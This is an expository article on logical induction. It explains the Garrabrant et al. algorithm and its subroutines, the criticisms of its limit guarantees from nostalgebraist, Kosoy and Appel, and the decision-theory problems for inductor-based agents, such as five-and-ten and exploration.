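Suppose nobody has yet computed the output of a program prg on input 7. The market prices "prg(7)=0" at 0.70 and "prg(7)=1" at 0.60. But prg(7) can have only one value, so coherent credences in these claims would add up to at most 1. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and then owes $1 for each claim that is true.

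| World | Trader owes | Trader's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | $2.00 | −$0.70 |
| Exactly one true | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Neither true | $0.00 | $1.30 |

At first the top row describes a plausible world, because propositional logic treats the two claims as unrelated and nothing in Dₙ connects them. The trade is therefore worth between −0.70 and 1.30. Once the deductive process contains "not both", or theorems that yield it by truth tables alone, that row drops out and the trade is worth between 0.30 and 1.30. The trader is now guaranteed at least 30 cents, although it still cannot tell what prg(7) is. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from forecasting methods that combine the predictions of many experts, because a trader only has to find one flaw in the prices and does not have to predict anything.

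A trade of this kind does the reasoner lasting harm only if it is repeated. Suppose the prices never move, the trader sells one share of each claim every day, and on day 10 the deductive process rules out both claims being true. After nine days the trader could be down by $6.30. On day 10 the worst case for every trade, including the old ones, becomes a gain of 30 cents. The trader is then up by at least $3 after that day's sale, and by at least $300 after a thousand days. This trader exploits the market, so a market that satisfies the criterion cannot keep these prices.

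The argument also works if each pair of claims comes up only once. Suppose the market prices "prg(n)=0" and "prg(n)=1" on day n, and the two prices add up to at least 1.30 on infinitely many days. The deductive process may take longer to settle each pair than the one before, perhaps 2^n days for the nth. A trader that sold every overpriced pair would accumulate more and more unsettled bets. It could still lose up to 70 cents on each, so its possible losses would have no limit.

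It can avoid this by keeping only one bet open at a time. It sells an overpriced pair, waits until the deductive process has excluded "both", and then sells the next overpriced pair. After k settled bets it is up by at least 0.30 × k, or 0.30 × k − 0.70 while another bet is open. It never risks more than 70 cents in total, and its winnings have no limit. To find out whether a bet has settled, it runs the deductive process for as long as its time allows, so it may find out late, but this only delays the next sale.

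A market that satisfies the criterion can therefore overprice such a pair by 30 cents, or by any other fixed margin, on only finitely many days. The reasoner must eventually treat the sentences in each pair as mutually exclusive on the day it prices them, long before the deductive process reaches them.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version in which the trader keeps many bets open. The trader tracks the total number of shares in bets that are not yet sure to pay, and shrinks each new bet to keep this total within a limit. They conclude that no efficient method can keep finding investments with a guaranteed return of some fixed percentage.

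These descriptions break the continuity rule, since "sell if the prices add up to 1.30" is a sharp threshold. A permitted trader could instead sell max(0, a + b − 1) shares of each claim, where a and b are the two prices. At prices of 0.70 and 0.60, it sells 0.3 shares of each for a total of 39 cents. Once the deductive process rules out both claims being true, the trader owes at most 30 cents, so it keeps at least 9 cents.

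### MarketMaker

The algorithm that produces a logical inductor has one great advantage over the traders, which is that it reads their formulas for the day before it sets the day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues build it from three subroutines. The one that sets the prices is MarketMaker, and it deals with a single trader. Given the strategy Tₙ and all earlier prices, it finds prices for day n at which

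W(Tₙ) ≤ 2^(−n) in every world W.

The proof begins by showing that there are prices at which the day's trade gains nothing at all.

1. Take the finitely many sentences that Tₙ mentions. A list of prices for them is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1.
2. Define an adjustment that moves each price p to max(0, min(1, p + x)), where x is the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices. Prices go up where the trader wants to buy and down where it wants to sell, but they stay between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price is an odd operation, but it does what the proof needs.
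3. Since the trader's formulas are continuous, so is the adjustment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was.
4. At such a point, a sentence that the trader still wants to buy must already cost $1, since otherwise the adjustment would have raised its price. A sentence that it still wants to sell must cost nothing. Nobody can profit in any world by paying $1 for a share that is worth at most $1, or by giving away a share for nothing. Hence W(Tₙ) ≤ 0 in every world.

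For the continuous seller of the two exclusive claims, the adjustment moves prices of 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.40 and 0.30. The seller makes no trades at these new prices, so they are a fixed point. The trader that buys 0.5 − p shares of the paradoxical sentence C moves any price p to 0.5, which is a fixed point. The forbidden trader, which buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, would move the price to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second. No price would be a fixed point, so the proof would fail.

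Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists but gives no way to find it, and its coordinates may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trade gains at most 2^(−n). The search must succeed because the gain varies continuously with the prices and there are lists of fractions arbitrarily close to the fixed point. A program can check each list because, at given prices, the gain depends only on the truth values of the sentences in Tₙ, and there are finitely many ways to assign them.

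If MarketMaker does this every day, the trader's total gain in any world is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never reaches $1, so the trader does not exploit the market. Because this bound holds in every world, even the absurd ones, MarketMaker does not need the deductive process.

### Budgeter

There are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, but MarketMaker can handle only one, so the algorithm adds them together and has MarketMaker defend against the sum. Budgeter first caps what each trader can lose, because otherwise one trader's losses could hide another's gains. If one trader gains a dollar every day and another loses a dollar every day, their sum gains nothing, and a market that is safe against the sum could still lose without limit to the first trader.

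It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and produces a modified trader whose trades B₁, B₂ and so on satisfy

W(B₁ + … + Bₙ) ≥ −b for every day n and every W in PC(Dₙ).

Each day, Budgeter calculates how much the trader has left in each plausible world, which is b plus the trader's gains so far in that world. If the day's trade could lose more than that in any plausible world, Budgeter scales the whole trade down until it can't. If the original trader's losses would have reached b on an earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day, Budgeter blocks all trades after that day.

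With a budget of $1, the trader that sells one share of each exclusive claim every day, at 0.70 and 0.60, can trade in full on day 1, when it could lose 70 cents. On day 2 it has 30 cents left in the worst world, and its next trade could lose another 70 cents. Budgeter cuts that trade to three sevenths of its size, so that the total possible loss is exactly $1. Budgeter then blocks every trade from day 3 on, even if the deductive process shows on day 10 that the claims can't both be true and the trader was right.

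With a budget of $7, Budgeter would not have changed any of the trader's trades, since the trader's worst position before day 10 is −$6.30. Any trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget leaves all its trades unchanged.

The algorithm uses the deductive process directly only to decide which worlds are still plausible. If a trader has bought shares in a sentence that the deductive process then refutes, the money it spent on them is lost in every plausible world, and the trader can bet less in future. Traders can also run the deductive process themselves and bet on what they find.

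### TradingFirm

The remaining subroutine, TradingFirm, combines the traders. It needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and treats each pair as a trader. On day n it runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, that is the trader's order for the day. Otherwise the trader does nothing. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.

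The trader in place k joins on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. TradingFirm cannot know how large a budget each of them needs, so it includes a copy with each budget of 1, 2, 3 and so on dollars, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). If B(k,b) stands for the trades of that copy up to and including day n, and F for the firm's own trades over the same days, then

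F = the sum of 2^(−k−b) × B(k,b) over all k and b.

There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day a program can compute a budget above which Budgeter changes nothing. All copies with larger budgets trade identically, so TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step.

The weights keep the losers from hiding a winner. The copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm's share of that loss is at most b × 2^(−k−b). These amounts add up to $2 over the whole list. Whatever the other copies do, therefore,

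W(F) ≥ 2^(−k−b) × W(B(k,b)) − 2

in every plausible world. If any single copy wins without limit, so does the firm.

### Why no trader exploits the result

On each day n, the full algorithm runs TradingFirm on all earlier prices to get its combined strategy, then runs MarketMaker on that strategy to get the day's prices. The proof that these prices satisfy the criterion combines the three inequalities.

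1. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It has a place k on the list. Leaving out its trades before day k changes its worth by no more than a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market.
2. Its losses have a limit. With a large enough budget b, Budgeter leaves it unchanged, so the copy B(k,b) exploits the market too.
3. By the inequality for TradingFirm, W(F) then has no upper limit.
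4. By the inequality for MarketMaker, W(F) is always below $1. This is a contradiction, so no such trader exists.

TradingFirm is not efficiently computable, because it runs a growing number of programs with time limits set by polynomials of ever higher degree. MarketMaker can still limit its profits, as it can for any trader whose strategies are computable. No polynomial-time trader can exploit the reasoner, because the reasoner runs for far longer than any of them and sets its prices after their strategies are fixed.

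The inequalities also give an explicit ceiling on each trader's winnings. Since W(F) is below 1, and is at least 2^(−k−b) × W(B(k,b)) − 2, it follows that

W(B(k,b)) < 3 × 2^(k+b).

With a budget of $1, the fifth trader on the list can end up with at most $192, while the limit for the fiftieth is nearly $7 quadrillion.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They give no figure for its running time, which depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries the fractions, and they specify neither order. But the running time is clearly enormous. If the day's strategies mention 40 sentences, there are about a trillion ways to assign truth values to them, and a straightforward version of MarketMaker goes through all of these for each set of prices it tries.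 A user also can't make the algorithm concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

There must be some trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days its prices need to settle, but the 2016 paper does not quantify it. It does prove a limit that applies to every logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computations. The price of a provable sentence approaches 1, but no program can say by which day it will be close. Suppose there were one that took a sentence A and a margin and returned a day after which, if A is provable, its price stays within that margin of 1. One could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

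1. Look for a proof of A.
2. Look for a margin, and a day later than the one the program returned for it, on which the price of A is at least that margin below 1.

If A is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If A is not provable, the criterion implies that its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches together would therefore decide whether A is provable, but no program can do that for axioms of this strength, so the supposed program cannot exist. Mercier and colleagues complained that nobody can tell how close a limiting method has come to its limit, and the same complaint applies to logical inductors. Critics and defenders have argued since 2016 over how much asymptotic guarantees are worth.

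Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that one way to make a usable system might be to pick a narrow domain and a modest collection of very fast traders. A designer could then look for approximately stable prices with standard numerical methods such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They wrote that it was still to be tested whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns.

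### The order of the traders

The list of traders has to start somewhere, and traders near the top have more influence. Suppose that on day 20 only the first two traders on the list take an interest in Goldbach's conjecture, and that neither has traded before. One of them buys 0.9 − p shares when the price is p, so it wants to push the price towards 0.9. The other buys 0.2 − p shares and pushes towards 0.2. Adding up the weights over all budgets gives the trader in first place a total weight of 1/2 and the trader in second place 1/4. If the optimist comes first, the two orders cancel when

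1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.2 − p) = 0,

which puts the price at about 0.67. If the pessimist comes first, the price is about 0.43. Nothing about Goldbach's conjecture has changed, only the order of two programs on a list.

The order also affects how soon the market is sure to correct a mistake. One example is the earlier trader that sells one share of each exclusive claim every day, with the prices stuck at 0.70 and 0.60 and the exclusion proved on day 10. If the trader is fifth on the list, it joins on day 5 and its worst position is −$3.50, so a budget of $4 is enough. Its winnings then cannot exceed $1,536. It makes 30 cents a trade, so the prices must change within 5,120 days of its joining. If it is twentieth, it joins after the exclusion is proved, so a budget of $1 is enough, but the ceiling on its winnings is about $6.3 million and the time limit is about 21 million days. These are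 upper limits, and other traders may correct the prices much sooner.

A trader low on the list can still gain influence over prices. Budgeter lets a trader risk its budget plus its winnings so far, so a trader that keeps winning can place larger bets, while one that has lost its budget can place none. Prices mostly reflect the order of the list at first, then increasingly reflect which traders have been right. Recent work also treats the order as an expression of preference.

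MarketMaker's choice among acceptable prices is also arbitrary. The continuous seller of the two exclusive claims stops trading at any prices that add up to 1 or less, including 0.40 and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, and 0 and 0. If no other trader trades on the claims, the market gets the first acceptable pair MarketMaker tries. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that how a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

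The criterion does not favour any of these choices, because it does not constrain prices over any finite number of days. A logical inductor whose prices are all changed to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor.

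## Criticism of the limit results and the replies, from 2016

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post that announced logical induction, described a "computable (though inefficient) algorithm that outpaces deduction". Garrabrant and colleagues make this claim precise. If a program can write out a sequence of provable sentences in polynomial time, the credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process needs far more than n days to prove that sentence. They also prove that the credence in each sentence converges to a limit and that these limits are jointly coherent. All of these results concern the limit as n goes to infinity.

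### The objection about finite time

The blogger nostalgebraist criticised the paper in a Tumblr post and defended the criticism, as IAFF User 240, on a forum whose discussions the Alignment Forum now hosts. The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited winnings by a trader, but it doesn't limit how long the reasoner can take to correct the prices that the trader is exploiting. Knowing that a program is a logical inductor therefore gives no information about its credences on any day within an agent's lifetime.

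The guarantees also apply only to each pattern separately. For each pattern and margin of error, there is a day after which the reasoner stays within the margin, but there need not be a day by which it has learned all the patterns. On day 1,000 of the 2016 algorithm, only the first thousand traders on the list have had any influence. If the program were changed to stop adding traders at some number too large to reach in a lifetime, the theorems of the 2016 paper would no longer apply to it, but no user would ever see a different price. So if the original algorithm gives good credences within a lifetime, something other than the criterion must explain why.

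The long-run results for logical induction give less reason for optimism about practice than such results usually do in computer science, where methods that have them tend to work on problems of ordinary size too. No program can compute the day by which the price of a provable sentence will be close to 1, and refining the algorithm would not change this. A faster version might finish each day's work in reasonable time but never get through enough days for the price to come close to 1.

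Nostalgebraist also argued that trying every trader gives no insight into reasoning, and compared it to finding where a curve crosses zero by testing all fractions in an arbitrary order. This search can get as close to a crossing as one likes, but only because it leaves no fraction out. Newton's method can also get that close, but it uses the slope at the current guess to find a better one.

Structural risk minimisation, a method in statistics, chooses among ever larger classes of models. Any order of the classes would work in the long run, but starting with the simple ones makes the method useful on small samples, and a formula for the expected error shows why. The 2016 algorithm also works with any order of traders, but there is no theorem showing which order is good.

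### Solomonoff induction and the order of the traders

The fullest reply came from Vanessa Kosoy, who had adapted the method from theorems to observations. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, describes a forecaster that assigns probabilities to whole sequences of future observations, and gamblers who bet against it. If a bet pays β(x) when the sequence turns out to be x, its price is the amount that the forecaster expects it to pay. The gambler's net gain is therefore

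β(x) − E[β],

where E is the average under the forecast. The forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler cannot make an infinite profit on a finite budget. Kosoy proves that for every countable list of gamblers there is a forecaster that dominates all of them.

In the forum discussion, Kosoy compared this with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that might be generating the observations. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. No computer can carry it out in full, but researchers study it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate. Solomonoff induction has no uniform speed of learning either. If two hypotheses agree about the first million observations, those observations cannot distinguish them, and a hypothesis with a small starting weight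 takes longer to prevail. Kosoy proposed weighting traders by program length in the same way, so that traders that look for simple patterns come early.

This answers the complaint that the order has to be arbitrary. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference to Solomonoff induction, but Kosoy did not know whether the same holds for a market of traders, especially once their running time is limited. Nostalgebraist was interested in what a good order could achieve, but thought any success would then be due to the order. Kosoy agreed that dominance is too weak by itself and regarded it as a step towards stronger results.

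Kosoy had a better answer to the example of the altered program. A market that stops at N traders still has the guarantee for those N. Each theorem about learning a given pattern to within a given margin relies on one trader, so it still holds if that trader is among the N. Nostalgebraist replied that a finite market keeps only finitely many of the infinitely many guarantees. That is true, but a user needs only finitely many. The rule for combining traders and setting prices is also useful on a short list of traders, unlike testing fractions in an arbitrary order.

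### A ceiling on each gambler's winnings

Kosoy also stated a bound that holds on every day, which one can get by keeping track of the amounts in the proof of dominance. Give gambler k a weight ξ(k), and divide that weight among copies with different budgets, with a fraction ζ(c) for the copy that has c dollars. The weights ξ add up to 1, and so do the fractions ζ. Suppose that up to day m the gambler's worst possible position has stayed above −b. Then its best possible position up to day m is at most

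(sum of c × ζ(c) over all c) ÷ (ξ(k) × sum of ζ(c) over all c > b).

The ceiling is the average budget divided by the total weight of the gambler's copies that have more than b dollars. The reasoning is the same as for the ceiling on a trader's winnings in the 2016 algorithm. The result is slightly tighter because Kosoy's forecaster allows the gamblers no combined profit, and because the calculation counts every copy that can afford to place all of the gambler's bets in full, not just one.

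If ξ(k) is 2^(−k) and ζ(c) is 2^(−c), the average budget is $2, and the kth gambler can win at most 4 × 2^k dollars if it never risks a full dollar. That is $128 for the fifth gambler and about $4.2 million for the twentieth.

Such a ceiling works like a mistake bound in online learning, the study of methods that predict one item at a time. A mistake bound limits the total number of errors a method can make. In Kosoy's example, every second digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats the one before it, while the others may follow no rule. Suppose a gambler buys a $1 ticket on a repeat whenever one is due and the forecaster gives it a probability of 0.9 or less, gaining at least 10 cents each time. (A permitted gambler needs a soft threshold just above 0.9, which does not affect the count.) If the gambler is fifth on the list, the forecaster can make this error at most 1,280 times, and if the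 gambler is twentieth, about 42 million times.

A gambler that reinvests its winnings gives a much tighter limit. Suppose it starts with 50 cents and always buys as many tickets as it could afford at 90 cents each. Its money then grows by at least a ninth with every error, so the ceiling limits the forecaster to at most 52 such errors if this gambler is fifth on the list, and at most 151 if it is twentieth. A low place on the list therefore matters less than the dollar ceilings suggest.

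The bound does not limit when the errors happen, so the forecaster could make its 52 errors in a row or a thousand years apart. The bound also does not limit the computation behind each forecast, which Kosoy deliberately leaves aside.

It also implies little about claims that take a long time to settle, for which outpacing deduction matters most. The trader described earlier sells overpriced pairs of exclusive claims, one pair at a time. If the deductive process settles the nth pair on day 2^n, a trader that sells a pair on day 4 has to wait until day 16 to sell another, and then until day 65,536. By then 179 years have passed and it has won two bets. The third will settle on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. The market could overprice every pair in the meantime without the trader getting close to its ceiling.

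A sensible ceiling on traders' gains has to depend on the trader, as Kosoy's does. Three consecutive digits of π have 1,000 possible values, and for each value there is a trader with that value written into its program. If the digits are too remote for anyone to compute in time, and the reasoner gives each value a credence of about 1/1,000, one of these traders will multiply its money by about 1,000 without any reasoning. There are always more such digits, so no single ceiling can cover every trader. Nostalgebraist drew a different conclusion, that a framework in which the obvious stronger guarantee is unattainable may be the wrong framework.

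### The limiting credences as a constant sequence

Let P∞(A) be the reasoner's final credence in A, the value at which its credence settles. In 2018 Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, argued in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a market charging these final credences as prices every day from the start can be exploited, even though they are coherent. No program can compute these prices, so the market is already not a logical inductor as defined. The paper argues that any other prices that never change can be exploited too.

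1. Take an infinite string of 0s and 1s about which the axioms say nothing. For each m there are 2^m sentences of the form "the string begins with these m digits", and exactly one of them is true.
2. If the prices of these 2^m sentences did not add up to 1, a trader could exploit the market by buying or selling all of them. So they add up to 1, and at least one sentence costs no more than 2^(−m).
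3. A trader goes through all these sentences, for m = 1, then m = 2, and so on. Each day it sells what it holds and buys a dollar's worth of the next sentence. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it never stands to lose more than $1.
4. When it reaches the cheapest sentence with m = 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which would be worth $1,024 if the sentence were true. With larger m the possible winnings grow without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

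The post also built such a tree from sentences about the consistency of arithmetic. A commenter pointed out that some of its branches are impossible, because some of these sentences imply others, and suggested using self-referential sentences instead. The argument still holds after this correction.

The result seemed to trivialise the criterion, because the unfinished credences pass the test but their limit does not. Appel concluded that the criterion was too strong and that it restricted how prices move towards the limit more than the limit itself. The trader above has no insight into the string and is never guaranteed a profit, but it occasionally holds a very low-priced bet with a very large possible payoff.

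Appel considered two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One would count a trader's winnings only if the worlds in which they are unlimited have a positive probability. The other would require the trader's worth to grow to infinity and stay high, whereas this trader is usually down $1, with an occasional peak. The same commenter sketched a trader that defeats the second proposal. It buys a share in φ₁, then one in "φ₁ and φ₂", then one in "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃", and so on, choosing the sentences so that the nth share costs at most 2^(−n) dollars. It spends at most $1 in total, and if all the sentences are true, each of its infinitely many shares pays $1.

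A later reply was that the criterion should apply to a method of setting prices, and should hold for every deductive process given to the method. Constant prices fail this version. Suppose the axioms leave a sentence A open, and one process reveals A on the first day while another reveals not-A. Any fixed price for A is either at least 50 cents too low in the first case or at least 50 cents too high in the second, and a trader can exploit it by buying or selling a share every day. The final credences for one deductive process amount to foreknowledge of what that process will reveal, and they are useless for another. The 2016 algorithm passes because it takes the deductive process as an input and its proof works for any such process.

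According to a forum comment written from memory, unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, goes further. It starts from a weaker criterion that lets constant prices pass, and finds that any method that meets this criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The extra strength Appel noticed would then make no difference to a method that really learns. But the comment gives no proof and includes the caveat that the theorem may need further assumptions. The simpler argument about A does not depend on this result. The puzzle has little bearing on a bounded agent in any case, since such an agent never holds the final credences.

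### Whether the criterion is too strong

A 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, which also looks for an agent's preferences in the order of its traders, makes nearly the opposite complaint to nostalgebraist's. It grants that a reasoner should learn that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3, because the digits follow a pattern. But the binary digits of a number like π look random, so a sensible reasoner would give each a credence of 1/2 until it computed it. A logical inductor must, in the limit, have the nth digit right by day n, which the sequence calls an absurdly high standard for a bounded agent.

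The example is sound, because a program can compute the nth binary digit of π in time polynomial in n, so an efficiently computable trader can do this each day and bet on the answer. If the price of the right answer stayed away from 1, that trader would exploit the market. But this requires the reasoner only to have done a calculation, not to find a pattern where there is none. No known method computes the 2^n-th digit fast enough for such a trader, so a credence of 1/2 on day n may be exactly right. The sequence's claim that a suitable trader exists for any computable sequence is therefore too strong.

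*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that the criterion permits very different prices for the same sentences. It describes two logical inductors that price the same sequence of hard sentences. One keeps its prices near 1/2. The other is built to resist exploitation by traders with enough extra time to compute the answers, so its prices approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The average of the two markets is not a logical inductor, because it prices true sentences near 3/4 and false ones near 1/4. A trader that can't compute the answers can read them off these prices, then buy the true sentences and sell the false ones.

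The excess, then, is in the number of calculations the reasoner must keep up with. It has to match every polynomial-time program on every sequence of sentences. The sequence of posts is right that no shortcut is known, and it suggests admitting only traders that are simple by some measure, such as the length of the shortest program that does the same job, and listing them in order of simplicity.

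This would not remove the example that motivates it, since a program that computes digits of π and bets on them is short. Excluding that trader would require a limit on running time. Length also needs a practical definition. No program can find the shortest equivalent of every other program, but one can count the characters of a program as written. Reordering the traders without excluding any would change how soon the market learns things but leave the criterion as strong as before.

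Limiting traders to programs below a fixed length would still help with nostalgebraist's objection. There are only finitely many such programs, so the highest of the ceilings on their winnings applies to all of them. However, the inductor would no longer be guaranteed to learn every efficiently computable pattern. The sequence offers this limit as an example and says that no approach yet seems especially principled.

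### What can improve by a given day

The criterion is silent about particular days, but the 2016 algorithm is not. On day n, MarketMaker sets prices at which the traders' combined order gains at most 2^(−n) in any world. Suppose the kth trader on the list is the continuous seller of two exclusive claims, that it still has its money, and that nobody else bets on these claims. Its copies have a total weight of 2^(−k). If the two prices add up to 1 + s, the copies together sell 2^(−k) × s shares of each claim, and they gain 2^(−k) × s × (1 + s) if both claims are false. This cannot exceed 2^(−n), so

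s × (1 + s) ≤ 2^(−(n − k)).

Ten days after the trader joins, the prices can add up to at most about 1.001. This doesn't require a proof to arrive first or the trader to win anything. The incoherence disappears because a trader on the list bets against it and no other trader bets to preserve it.

If other traders do defend the overpricing, it isn't corrected until they lose money. Suppose the same mistake recurs every day and each bet settles within d days. A trader that keeps one bet open at a time can then place a new one about every d days. Because its winnings have a ceiling, the mistake must end within about d × (ceiling ÷ gain per bet) days after the trader joins. If the mistake comes and goes, the ceiling limits only the number of winning bets and doesn't set a date by which the mistake must end. If the claims take ever longer to settle, as in the example of the 179 years, even a mistake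 that recurs every day may outlast any agent.

Whether an agent is "less incoherent" on a given day therefore depends on the list of traders, the money they have left and the proofs found so far. Unlike measures of incoherence that count every bet a bookie could offer, this one leaves out bets that no trader on the list has made yet. Traders near the top of the list have more influence, so a designer who cared about arithmetic could put traders that check arithmetic there.

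Protecting a market against more powerful traders takes either more computation per day or more days. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows how many more days are enough in one case. If polynomial-time traders cannot exploit a market, then exponential-time traders cannot exploit the market formed by sampling its prices and its deductive process only on days 2^(2^n), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. By day 2^(2^n), a polynomial-time trader has had time to do everything an exponential-time trader could do by its nth day, so the original market already resists the same strategy. But the fifth day of the sampled market is day 4,294,967,296 of the original, nearly 12 million years after the start.

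## From beliefs to choices, 2017 to 2023

A logical inductor assigns credences but does not act on them. The agent is itself a program, so "the agent takes this action today" is a sentence about a computation, and the inductor assigns it a credence like any other. For each available action, the simplest agent built on an inductor calculates the utility it expects supposing it takes that action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

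### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose that every day this agent must take either $5, with utility 0.5, or $10, with utility 1. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to settle permanently on $5.

The credence in B given A is P(A and B) ÷ P(A). Suppose that one day the credence in "the agent takes 10" is 0.001. Of this, 0.000001 is credence in "the agent takes 10 and its utility is 1", and the rest is credence that the agent takes 10 and its utility is 0. The expected utility of taking 10 is then 0.000001 ÷ 0.001, or 0.001. The agent correctly expects 0.5 from taking 5, so it takes 5.

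A better-informed trader can bet against the low figure. It buys one share of "the agent takes 10 and its utility is 1" and sells 0.001 shares of "the agent takes 10", at no net cost. If the agent took 10, the trader would gain 99.9 cents. But the agent takes 5, so all these shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing.

In Garrabrant's example, a trader that starts with most of the market's money takes the other side of this bet. It would lose heavily if the agent took 10, but the bet keeps the agent from doing so. The other traders can't make enough money elsewhere to outbid it. In the 2016 algorithm, all the traders together gain less than $1, so as long as this one loses nothing, the others' combined gains also stay below $1.

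The prices are incoherent, since taking 10 guarantees a utility of 1 and the two sentences should therefore have the same price. But they differ by less than a tenth of a cent, and the logical induction criterion allows errors that shrink to zero. Because the agent never takes 10, both prices rightly tend to 0. The agent's choice depends on their ratio, which the criterion does not constrain.

Agents that reason by proof have a similar problem. If an agent takes 5, the sentence "if it takes 10, it gets nothing" is true in logic because its first part is false. An agent that found a proof of this sentence early in its search would take 5, which would make the sentence true.

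Sam Eisenstat noted in a comment on Garrabrant's post that this particular example has an easy solution. One can adjust the inductor so that its prices obey propositional logic and proved sentences have credence 1. It would then give credence 1 to the sentence that taking 10 brings a utility of 1. But an agent needs an inductor when it cannot prove the consequences of its choices and must learn them from experience, and it has no experience of an action it never takes.

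### Exploration and its costs

One repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally. Whenever its credence that it will take an action falls below a small number ε, say 0.01, it takes that action. This needs no random-number generator. If the price of "the agent takes 10" drops below one cent, the agent takes 10 and anyone who bought the share receives $1. If the price stays higher and the agent hardly ever takes 10, traders profit by selling. The price therefore settles near one cent, and the agent takes 10 on about one day in a hundred, on days that the traders cannot predict.

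The trader betting against 10 now loses almost a dollar per contract on each of those days, until it runs out of money. The expected utility of 10 rises to about 1, and the agent takes 10 on all but about 1% of days. Another commenter asked whether funding traders who keep the price of every action above ε could replace exploration. Eisenstat replied that it could not, because conditional bets lose money only if the agent takes the action.

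Exploring does little harm here, since taking $5 on one day in a hundred lowers the average utility from 1 to 0.995. But an agent that faces a thousand decisions, each with one fatal option that it tries 1% of the time, has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving them all.

A more serious problem is that an exploring agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it acts by choice. Garrabrant shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people for being the sort who pass up a small gain. Here the predictor is the agent's own inductor. The agent receives the 5 or 10 points it takes, plus 100 points multiplied by its credence, before acting, that it would take 5. (Dividing the points by 1,000 gives utilities.)

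| Credence in "the agent takes 5" | Points if it takes 5 | Points if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that reliably takes 5 gets 104 points on most days, and one that reliably takes 10 gets 11. But the inductor cannot predict on which days the agent will explore, so exploring does not change the credence for that day. In each row, taking 10 brings 5 more points, so the agent learns to take 10 and ends up with about 11 points a day.

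The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, and that both begin by cooperating. The opponent cannot predict the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent does better when it defects than when it cooperates. It therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this.

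A fixed rate of exploration also means that the agent never stops making deliberate mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration*, which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, lets the rate fall to zero. Give each efficiently computable set X of days a weight p(X), with weights that add up to 1. On day n, the agent explores with probability

sum of p(X) ÷ k over all sets X that contain day n,

where day n is the kth day in X. The total tends to 0 as n grows. But the expected number of explorations in the first k days of X is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), which has no upper limit. The agent therefore keeps testing its actions on every pattern of days that it could recognise, though very slowly. The term for a set with weight 1/8 contributes one expected exploration in the set's first 1,674 days and ten in about 3 × 10^34.

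Even this may fail when feedback is slow. To ensure that the agent explores, one can rely on a trader that sells "the agent explores today". If the agent stopped exploring while the price was still 1/k on the kth day, the trader would collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on without limit. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* points out that this argument may fail if the market takes ever longer to find out whether the agent explored. A trader that keeps only one bet open at a time, and can therefore sell only on days 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, would collect less than a third of a dollar in total. A note since added to the post calls it correct but not very relevant, because the agent will still explore infinitely often if some of the days in the set have good feedback.

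### Following a policy chosen in advance

The other obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concerns an agent that would do better to ignore something it has learned. Let b be a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent sees b and then takes 5 or 10 points. If b is 1, the agent also gets 100 points times a predictor's credence that the agent would have taken 5 if b had been 0. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent but does not yet know b.

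Before seeing b, the agent can compare two policies, assuming that the predictor foresees each of them correctly:

- Take 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1. This brings 5 points in the first case and 110 in the second, an average of 57.5.
- Always take 10. This brings 10 points in both cases.

The first policy is better, but an agent that has already seen b will not follow it. If b is 0, the agent cannot get the bonus, so 10 points are better than 5. If b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. It therefore takes 10 points every time and averages 10.

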